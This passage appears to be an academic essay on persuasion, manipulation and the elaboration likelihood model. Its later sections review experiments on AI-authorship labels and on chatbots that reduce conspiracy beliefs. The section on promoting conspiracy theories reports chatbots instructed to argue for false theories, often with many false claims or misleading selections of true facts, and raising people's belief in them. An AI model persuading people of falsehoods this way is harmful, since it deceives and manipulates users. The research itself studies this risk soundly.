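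That may be true of the process in general, since the first item on many other lists really is the best or most relevant. But it doesn't help much in judging a persuader, because that depends on whether the person being persuaded is responding to a reason on this occasion. Similarly, a smoke alarm has the function of detecting fires, but it hasn't detected one when burnt toast sets it off.

### Following a cue and recognising a reason

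Douglas accepts that nudges often express recommendations but doubts that people recognise them as such. In a similar case, someone who finds receipts on the ground always assumes that a stranger dropped them to recommend the shop. If a stranger occasionally did this, the person would perceive a recommendation but not recognise one, because they would have believed the same about any receipt.

Douglas applies this to food placement, citing a 2016 experiment by Kroese and colleagues in which putting healthy food where people would notice it worked equally well whether or not the experimenters disclosed their motives. Only 3 of 91 people exposed to the nudge could identify it afterwards. Douglas concludes that people probably respond to how noticeable the food is, not to the intention behind its position. The evidence for defaults is more favourable to Levy. In a 2006 study, people were more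 likely to say they had chosen an option because it was "what the experimenters wanted" if it had been the default.

Kroese's result is not decisive, because disclosure would also make no difference if customers already took the placement as advice. A better test would be to tell some customers that the staff had arranged the food at random. The nudge should then become less effective if people were following a recommendation, but not if they were taking what they noticed first.

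Darke and colleagues' study of student opinion polls comes close to such a test. Students who might have to sit the exam, and so had more reason to think, gave more weight to the larger poll, treating it more like evidence. The others followed the polls too, but gave no more weight to the larger one. Levy's defence of cues therefore seems to apply best to people who are thinking enough to notice a bad cue.

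One might object that this sensitivity doesn't matter if the cue usually leads people to good decisions. Andreas Schmidt, whose view Douglas examines, holds that a way of deciding is rational if it reliably helps a person achieve their ends in that type of environment. Douglas responds with a case in which the cafeteria staff openly spray a hormone that makes prisoners thirsty, so that they drink a healthier amount of water. Thirst is usually a good guide, so the spray seems to pass Schmidt's test, but the staff hardly seem to be treating the prisoners as rational agents. A persuader can therefore lead people to good choices through a reliable process without engaging their reason.

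### Influence that bypasses reason

Some peripheral influence fits the match with bypassing reason well. Suppose an election official is free to choose the order of names on a ballot and puts a friend's name first. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates picks that name because it comes first. The name's position is no evidence of the friend's merits, the voter hasn't thought about those merits, and the official was counting on voters to choose this way.

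A persuader can also bypass reason harmlessly. Some urinals have an image of a fly meant to reduce splashing. The image gives users no reason to care about splashing, and McKenna suggests that it may bypass their critical capacities entirely. But few users would feel wronged if they found out why it was there.

Many cues are harder to classify because they are sometimes informative. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, thinks that "social proof", a tactic that exploits people's tendency to do what others do, can be manipulative without being deceptive, and cites its use in Nazi Germany and in Jim Jones's People's Temple. Yet a crowded restaurant is some evidence of good food if the diners chose it independently. If the owner paid them to sit there, the crowd is no longer evidence, even though a passer-by who goes in is following the same cue and thinking just as little.

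The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why philosophers find it hard to define bypassing reason in a way that sorts such cases correctly. On a strict definition, bypassing happens only when deliberation plays no part, which leaves out nagging, guilt trips and most everyday manipulation. A loose definition includes any non-rational influence, so someone who dresses up for a job interview counts as a manipulator. Much of what psychologists call peripheral persuasion counts as bypassing on the loose definition but not on the strict one.

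### The match as a warning sign

Defenders of the match can give up both general claims and still treat peripheral processing as a useful sign that an influence has bypassed reason, much as a fever is a sign of infection. The sign can be stronger or weaker, because elaboration is a matter of degree, and other facts can override it.

There are good reasons to treat it as a sign. People can't weigh an argument they haven't taken in, so whatever stops them from thinking about a message also stops its arguments from influencing them. The poll study also suggests that people who think less are worse at telling a good cue from a bad one. The table shows how the strength of the sign might vary.

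| Peripheral persuasion | Sign of bypassing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist's verdict on a question the audience can't assess | Very weak | The cue is good evidence, and the audience has nothing better |
| A majority opinion, with a hurried audience | Moderate | The cue may be informative, but few people will check |
| An irrelevant celebrity, with an inattentive audience | Strong | The cue has no bearing on the merits |
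| An irrelevant celebrity, with a distraction the persuader created | Very strong | The persuader has also made the arguments harder to consider |

The persuader in the last row offers people nothing worth thinking about and also interferes with their ability to think. Distraction makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, so a persuader who distracts an audience on purpose probably expects them to find fault with the message.

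Such a persuader might answer that audiences are always distracted by something. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with an analogy. Passengers on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Likewise, a persuader isn't entitled to distract people just because they are often distracted anyway.

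Careful processing, too, is only a sign that the persuader has engaged people's reason. The sign is less reliable if the persuader has picked a misleading frame, as the doctor did, or left out a fact the audience would want to know, as Anna did. It is most reliable when people can look for information themselves.

### When a change of attitude is rational

McKenna instead judges whether persuasion is rational by whether the new attitude rests on relevant reasons, not by how much thought went into it. Dan Kahan, who studies science communication, recommends presenting climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for businesses to innovate. McKenna argues that a conservative who changes their mind after such a message can be fully rational, because the framing has removed an obstacle to appreciating the scientific evidence and their new attitude rests on that evidence.

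This is right only if the evidence persuades the listener once the obstacle is gone. Another conservative might come to believe in climate change just because the proposed solution sounds attractive, which is no evidence that the problem exists. The methods of persuasion research can help tell these listeners apart. If researchers varied the quality of the scientific evidence and kept the frame constant, only the first listener would respond to the difference.

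Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, describes a wider group of "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. One example is reporting a finding through a source that the audience won't reject out of hand. Choosing such a source helps people reason if they would otherwise dismiss good evidence because they dislike the messenger. This is a reply to the possible objection that the choice exploits something non-rational, since evidence has the same weight whoever reports it. In ELM terms, a cue can lead people to the central route as well as substitute for it.

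McKenna still sees value in conscious deliberation. People who think through a wide range of reasons have a better chance of understanding an issue than people who follow a default, even if both end up with rational attitudes. An employee who stays in a pension scheme because the company enrolled them may be right to do so, but may not be able to tell when a different plan would suit them better.

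McKenna also denies that persuasion is permissible whenever it leads to a rational change of attitude. In an example from the philosopher George Tsai, a father, Peter, bombards his daughter Claire with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. Claire might be rational to accept them, but because they come from her father while she is still making up her mind, they put pressure on her and make it harder for her to reach her own decision. More elaboration would not necessarily relieve the pressure, since she would be thinking about Peter's arguments.

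### What the routes leave out

How people process a message doesn't reveal the persuader's intent. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a politician who wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment. Klenk counts this as manipulation because manipulators choose a method for its effectiveness, not because it reveals reasons to people. This politician would have used empty slogans if they had worked better. A sincere campaigner could give the same speech to the same voters, who would think about it in the same way.

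Philosophers disagree about whether intent matters this much. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theory by Massimo Renzo on which manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons. On that view, Klenk's politician probably isn't manipulating voters who support good policies for good reasons. If either Klenk or Renzo is right, researchers can't detect manipulation by studying the audience alone. They would also need to know what the persuader was prepared to say instead, on Klenk's view, or whether the persuader was trying to make people respond worse to their reasons, on Renzo's.

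The distinction between the routes also leaves out how reliable the cue is. If engineers could identify load-bearing walls no better than chance, their verdict would be worthless as evidence, but a homeowner who didn't know this would defer to them exactly as before. Laboratory measures of elaboration would give the same result whether or not the engineers were reliable, although the homeowner would have good grounds for leaving the wall alone only if they were.

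The distinction between the routes also does not depend on whether a message is true. A man who hears that it is a weekday and that the shop normally opens at this hour will reason in the same way whether the shop is open or closed. He could think about these facts equally carefully whether he heard them from an honest neighbour or a deceitful one.

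## Experiments on AI authorship as a cue

People who can't check a message themselves often judge it by its source. If a message is labeled as written by an AI system, they may rely on their general beliefs about machines. Researchers usually test this by keeping the message the same and changing the label.

### Two beliefs about machines

Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, introduced the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that people apply when they judge a machine's output. In its positive form, the rule is that machines are accurate and unbiased. Sundar was writing about news. Waddell (2026), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic*, quotes the passage: if a machine chose a story, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". In interviews reported in *When the source is a bot*, a dozen people applied the rule to the chatbot Bing-Chat,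 though nobody applied it to Google. One of them asked, "What do I know compared to it?" Another had never thought of opening the sources that the chatbot listed.

The negative form is the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and don't notice feelings. A person can hold both beliefs, trusting a machine to add up a tax bill but not to comfort a friend. The same label could therefore raise or lower trust, depending on the task.

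Researchers measure the heuristic with questionnaires. *Machine heuristic* (2024) describes a seven-item scale developed from three surveys of 1,129 people in total. In the first, 270 people answered open questions, and the later two tested which statements belonged together. A high score shows that someone holds the belief, but not that they used it to judge a particular message. Better evidence of use would be a label having a larger effect on people who scored high beforehand.

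In the ELM, an AI label would be a cue for people who give a message little thought and agree because they assume computers are usually right. The label could also change how closely people read, since someone who trusts machines may see no need to check. Careful readers might use it to judge how far to trust the message's figures. In the HSM, people could also apply the rule that computers are usually right while studying the arguments, or let it bias how they read an ambiguous passage.

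### A friendly chatbot with false answers

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's manner can weaken the negative form of the heuristic. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person picked a question from a set of samples and received an answer containing false information, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The chatbot was either more or less conversational, and it came with one of four arrangements for checking:

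- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people could press to see whether evidence supported the answer
- the same button, which people had to press before they could go on

The experiment tested eight combinations of conditions, with about 60 people in each. People trusted the more conversational chatbot more, and Liao and Sundar attribute this to those people believing less strongly that machines are mechanical and insensitive.

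A chatbot that converses well gives people a reason to doubt that machines are wooden, but its sensitivity to feelings is not evidence about ginger's effect on tumours. People seem to have let their impression of the chatbot's manner influence their judgment of its factual claims.

The icon made no difference to trust, McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. People who chose to check may already have been more suspicious, so comparing them with the rest probably exaggerates the effect of checking. The compulsory button is a fairer test because people were assigned to it at random.

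Since every chatbot gave false information, the experiment can't distinguish better judgment from general suspicion. If half the answers had been true, Liao and Sundar could have seen whether people who checked came to trust the true ones more and the false ones less.

### The same message under different labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model trained in US policy, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

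The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, which could easily be chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). Compared with no label, the AI label changed the increase by 0.11 points. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. People had noticed the labels, since 92 per cent of those who saw one believed it.

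The experiment is large enough to make a big penalty unlikely. At the edge of the interval, the AI label would reduce a message's effect by about 30 per cent (2.89 ÷ 9.74). But both labels contained the word "expert", so a plain "written by AI" label might reduce it more. Each person also saw just one message. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical Airbnb profiles, in which an AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A label might therefore matter more in a social media feed than in a survey.

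Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the expert group, only 45 per cent clearly described their partner as human afterwards, while 21 per cent suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

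AI labels lower people's ratings of a message. In a 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies, Kim, Lee and Park found that labelling news as AI-written reduced its credibility by a small but significant amount. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI rather than a human. But a reader can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise reports that the labels had limited broader effects.

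### When the label does matter

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, closely followed the design of the earlier conversation experiments but got a different result. Their 554 participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and debated a conspiracy theory about the disease. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when participants knew their partner was an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better because people would see a machine as neutral, but participants considered the supposed human more neutral.

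The difference is less secure than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group. There was no similar reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. If the 87 sceptics had not changed their minds at all, the average for everyone in the human group would have been:

(180 × 13 + 87 × 0) ÷ 267 ≈ 8.8 points

That is the pessimistic case, but it would remove most of the advantage over the AI label.

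If the advantage is real, it is a problem for the view that source cues have less influence when a topic matters to people. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people with a lot at stake may use the source as an additional way to judge accurately, not as a shortcut. The HSM allows for this, and students who might have to sit an exam did something similar when they gave more weight to the larger opinion poll. Ballot and colleagues also suspect that people had become warier of chatbots since the earlier study.

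A more pointed warning can change how people think during a conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some participants were warned that the model's training data favoured the opposing party and shown a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. They also wrote more and argued back more, which looks more like biased elaboration than a response to a simple cue, which might have led them to disregard the arguments.

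### Why a null effect is not evidence of good reasoning

Gallegos and colleagues' result does not show that readers judged the arguments on their merits, because people who ignore one cue may still be following another. Boissin and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion about their own chatbot when they attribute its success to the facts and evidence it provided. In a 2025 preprint of their study, Gallegos and colleagues explain that they had the model use evidence and expert endorsement to make its messages persuasive. A reader could have ignored the authorship label and deferred to the experts in the text.

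The two forms of the machine heuristic could also cancel each other out. If half of the readers trust machines and move 3 points further because of an AI label, and the other half distrust machines and move 3 points less, the average effect is zero even though the label influenced everyone.

A label may also make people read more closely, which helps good arguments and hurts bad ones. The table gives invented figures for how many points a message raises support:

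| Label | Sound argument | Flawed argument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Human | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Comparing only the averages would show no effect, but the argument's quality matters more under the AI label, with a gap of 10 points instead of 4. Gallegos and colleagues could not have detected this pattern because they tested no flawed messages.

### Crossing the label with the quality of the argument

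A proper test would vary the authorship label, the strength of the arguments and the readers' involvement separately. As with an expert source, a label that works as a cue should sway uninvolved readers whether the arguments are strong or weak, while a label that prompts closer reading should make only the strong arguments more persuasive. The weak arguments should contain real flaws, not just be ones that a test group disliked.

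Such an experiment would have to be very large. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 1,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. On the same assumptions, it would take about 4,000 people to detect a 3-point difference in the label's effect between strong and weak arguments, and about 16,000 to detect whether that difference changes by 3 points with involvement.

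Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, carried out part of this test with 505 Americans. Each person rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5, and half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it is traditional. Everyone saw the same kinds of comments, but under one of five labels. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label, with an overall average of 3.84. The fallacious ones did not:

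| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Compared with no label, the AI label had no noticeable effect on how well people spotted fallacies, but the human labels made them much worse at it. People who saw a human label also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests they relaxed when they thought a person had done the reasoning.

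This is better evidence about reasoning than a change in attitude would be, because the flaws were real and readers had everything they needed to find them. But Nahar and colleagues didn't vary involvement, and they asked readers to rate the logic, not to give their opinions on the issues. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises three studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

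### When the label is good evidence

Relying on an AI label is reasonable only to the extent that AI authorship predicts accuracy in the domain. Suppose that half the answers on a health website come from an AI and half from volunteers, and that the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the volunteers 70 per cent. A reader who can't assess an answer should be 80 per cent confident in it without a label and 90 per cent confident on learning that the AI wrote it. If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time about local history and the volunteers 80 per cent, the same label should lower the reader's confidence from 70 to 60 per cent. If both are equally accurate, the label should make no difference.

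*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* takes a stricter view, that a source label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category". But a category is evidence if the sources in it differ in accuracy from other sources. "AI" is a broad category, though. It covers systems that differ greatly in accuracy, and the label rarely identifies which one wrote the text or whether anyone checked it. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages by hand, so a reader who trusted those messages less because AI systems make mistakes would have been wrong to do so.

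Even an accurate source can't make every claim believable. Suppose someone puts the chance that ginger works better than chemotherapy at 1 in 10,000, and a chatbot is right about such questions 95 per cent of the time. If the chatbot endorses the claim, it becomes 19 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.05), which is still only about 1 in 500. The author's identity is irrelevant when readers are judging only whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given, as in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

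Evidence that machines are accurate would not show that they are unbiased, because a system can be accurate in every sentence and still argue for one side. Gallegos and colleagues had their model write in favour of each policy. If Anna asked a chatbot to make the case for the flood barrier and leave out the earlier failure, Bob would be wrong to infer from the AI label that the account was balanced.

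## Chatbot conversations that weaken or strengthen conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used a chatbot to give people evidence against conspiracy theories they believed, and their belief fell. Many psychologists have thought that evidence does little to change such beliefs because they meet a need, such as the desire for certainty. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that nobody had given believers good enough evidence, and they took the result as a sign of persuasion by the central route. Later experiments tested which parts of the conversation matter, and found that chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them.

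### Eight minutes with a chatbot

The procedure had four steps:

1. A participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100.
3. The chatbot received the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. It answered their specific evidence, and the conversation went on for three rounds.
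4. The participant rated the same sentence again.

The conversation lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The analysis included only people who had rated their theory at 50 or higher.

Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent. The researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. Belief in other well-known conspiracy theories also fell slightly. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

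Some of the published numbers were wrong. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the paper and the published analysis applied different screening criteria, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers who gave both ratings, rather than the 2,190 originally reported. The corrected data still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that persisted for two months. The original article also reported that belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in the control group in its two experiments, but those figures come from the uncorrected data.

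The doubt therefore concerns only the exact size of the effect. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the approach also works on antisemitic conspiracy beliefs, which have a much longer history.

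### Removing one part at a time

To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran eight versions of them with 1,290 believers.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original procedure | 10.9 |
| Chatbot has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
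| Participants know the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving detailed evidence | 10.3 |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the original. In a second experiment, 903 people had the full conversation, read a single message tailored to their belief, or talked about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated conversation. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect, though the figure could plausibly be as low as 58 per cent. Most of the effect probably doesn't depend on participants being able to reply.

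The effect doesn't seem to depend on warmth either. When told only to inform people, the chatbot did much less to build rapport, but belief fell just as much. The shorter replies contained about a third fewer factual claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2) but worked just as well. This counts against the idea that the number of arguments alone persuaded people, as it did uninvolved students in Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment, although 18 claims may still look like a lot.

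These null results have wide margins of error. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect, so a friendly tone could still contribute a few points.

The version without evidence also changed more than one thing. The chatbot still told people that their theory was false, but it then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 per cent of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. Someone who believes that the government murdered those victims has presumably thought about them already, and may resent the suggestion. Part of the gap between the two versions could therefore come from the added appeals, and not just from the missing evidence.

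A 2025 abstract of *Just the facts* said that the conversations had no effect without evidence. The full results show a small one. If belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did in the control group of the second experiment, the share of the effect that remains is:

(3.8 − 1.4) ÷ (10.9 − 1.4) ≈ 0.25

This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models. But it suggests that about a quarter of the effect comes from something other than evidence, perhaps the chatbot's firm assertion that the theory is false.

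The researchers also had an AI model rate how much the chatbot's first message in each conversation used each of 16 strategies, which they combined into five groups. Belief fell by 4.9 points more for each standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal, and by 3.2 points more for each standard deviation increase in references to credible sources and expert consensus. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change.

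Costello and colleagues treat the first two groups as support for an explanation based on evidence. But expert endorsement is also the standard example of a cue, and the two associations did not differ significantly in size. The researchers also did not randomise how often the chatbot cited experts. It may have cited them more when experts had examined a theory closely, and such theories may be easier to refute.

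Participants whose belief had fallen mostly said that facts and logic persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. These self-reports are weak evidence, because participants were asked what they found persuasive about the AI's comments, a wording that favors answers about content. People may also prefer to think that arguments changed their minds.

### Facts, values and bare verdicts

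In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A chatbot fact-checked the claim each person had described and tailored its arguments either to the information behind the claim or to the person's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim, and their effects did not differ significantly.

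The chatbot checked facts in both versions, so the comparison concerns only how it tailored its arguments and does not show that appeals to values work as well as facts. Both conversations also worked better than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. If people had only needed to be told the answer, the statement should have been enough.

### Theories only a few days old

A chatbot can draw on decades of work refuting the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but it has much less evidence to use in the first days after an assassination. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested two such cases. They studied the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, with 472 people who believed conspiracy theories about it, and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042.

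Some participants discussed their theory with a chatbot, some discussed an unrelated topic, and some read 15 fact-checked points about the event, with citations from news organisations. The table shows how much further belief fell in the first group than in the other two.

| Comparison group | Trump study | Kirk study |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| List of facts | 5.6 | 6.5 |

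The list alone seems to have reduced belief by only about one point (the first row minus the second). Facts seem to have little effect until someone connects them to a person's own reasons for believing a theory. But the conversation also took longer, and the chatbot urged people to change their minds, so tailoring may not explain the whole difference.

Almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about that shooting, the chatbot relied less on facts than chatbots had when discussing older theories. It put more emphasis on how little anyone knew, asked more open questions and more often told people to rely on credible sources. Belief fell by about as much as in the Kirk study, where the chatbot had more facts to use. A related project, *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, also reports that believers'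 conviction weakened after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in their theories.

So a chatbot doesn't need a stock of counterevidence to persuade believers. This is compatible with the component tests, because pointing out a theory's lack of evidence is also an argument, and often the best one available a week after the event. Participants' trust in the official explanation fits this reading. It rose in the Kirk study compared with the unrelated conversation, but not in the Trump study, where officials had little explanation to offer. If participants had merely wanted to please the chatbot, they might have reported more trust in both studies.

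In 34 conversations, the chatbot wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Anyone who had seen the news could spot that mistake, but most errors about flight paths or the melting point of steel would be much harder to notice.

The researchers also looked for effects on later beliefs. Two months after the first study, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property. Participants who had discussed the earlier attempt with the chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. But the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a church shooting soon afterwards. They seemed to reduce belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points a month later, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted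 for who had returned to the study.

These mixed results give little reason to think that the conversations teach people to judge claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found no lasting improvement in that skill. People may remember what they learned about one claim without getting better at judging others.

### Making the case for a conspiracy theory

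In all these studies the chatbot argued for what the evidence supported, so they can't show whether people respond to good evidence or to anything that looks like it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking system rated 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

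The table shows the average change in belief on the usual 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Instructions to argue for the theory | Instructions to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

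Truth had no consistent advantage unless the chatbot was told to be accurate. Claude was better at promoting the theories and Gemini at refuting them, while the two versions of GPT-4o without an accuracy instruction did both about equally well. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, was an exception because it usually refused to promote a theory or argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people whose GPT-5.2 chatbot was told to raise it.

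Participants did not find the case for the theories suspicious. In the first experiment, they gave its arguments an average rating of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the case against, and said it gave them more new information. They rated the two chatbots as about equally biased. Researchers using a standard pretest of argument strength might well have put the arguments for false theories in the strong message. The ratings may partly reflect the fact that participants had picked theories they already found half-believable.

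The chatbots also differed widely in how often they made false claims. When they had instructions to promote a theory, 41 per cent of Claude's claims were false, compared with 82 per cent of Grok's and 89 per cent of Gemini's. Yet Claude raised belief the most. A chatbot can evidently mislead people even when fewer than half of its claims are false, though this doesn't show that false claims are useless for persuasion, because the models differ in many other ways.

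### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23 to 6 per cent, and the increase in belief shrank by almost two-thirds. When it argued against them, it reduced belief about as much as before.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15 per cent of the conversations that should have promoted a theory, the chatbot did not do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest it did argue for the theory, but with only 64 per cent of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory. Their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered slightly more:

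Effect when the chatbot argued for the theory: 11.9 × 0.64 ≈ 7.6 points

Loss from weaker arguments: 11.9 − 7.6 = 4.3 points

Loss from not arguing for the theory: 7.6 − 4.6 = 3.0 points

The remaining increase is still troubling because it came mostly from true statements. A chatbot can mention suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, and combine two true statements to imply something false. Checking each claim might not reveal the deception, just as it wouldn't for the woman who uses only true statements to convince a man that a closed shop is open.

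### Where truth had the advantage

The averages don't show how the size of individual changes differed. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16 per cent of participants by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved 7 per cent that far. Promoting a theory seems to have persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while refuting one led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

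The difference was larger when people thought about telling others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, that proportion rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and by 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was significant. Participants may have wanted better grounds for a public claim than for a private suspicion. They never published the posts, so this measured only their intentions.

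After promoting a theory in the first experiment, the AI held a second conversation in which it rebutted its own false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The immediate correction protected participants, but as a result nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it. The evidence that changes in belief last two months comes only from conversations that argued against conspiracy theories.

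### Evidence that people can't check

Costello and colleagues linked their 2024 result to the central route because the change lasted and spread to other beliefs. Persistence is indirect evidence for this, and later studies have not reliably found the spread. Tests of individual components of the conversation are more convincing. Telling the chatbot to avoid evidence and reasoning removed most of the effect, while making its replies shorter or less warm made no detectable difference. People who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence also changed their minds more. But the researchers measured this willingness about 12 days after the conversation, so some participants may have reported it because they had changed their minds.

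Detailed evidence might also work as a cue. An answer full of dates, temperatures and agency names looks like an expert wrote it, and a reader might accept it for that reason without following the argument. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot give some believers equally specific facts that are irrelevant to their theory, such as the melting point of steel for someone who thinks aircraft spray chemicals on the public. If people weigh the content, irrelevant facts should barely change their beliefs. None of these experiments included that condition.

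If people do weigh the content, the participants who came to believe false theories probably took the central route too. They related what looked like evidence to their suspicions and drew a conclusion that would often have been reasonable if the evidence had been true and complete. Costello and colleagues describe the process as "truth-blind from the receiver's side", because people can't check the claims during a conversation. Like the candidate Jones when he quoted Scripture to religious voters, the chatbot would then have used people's capacity to weigh reasons instead of bypassing it, even though it misled them.

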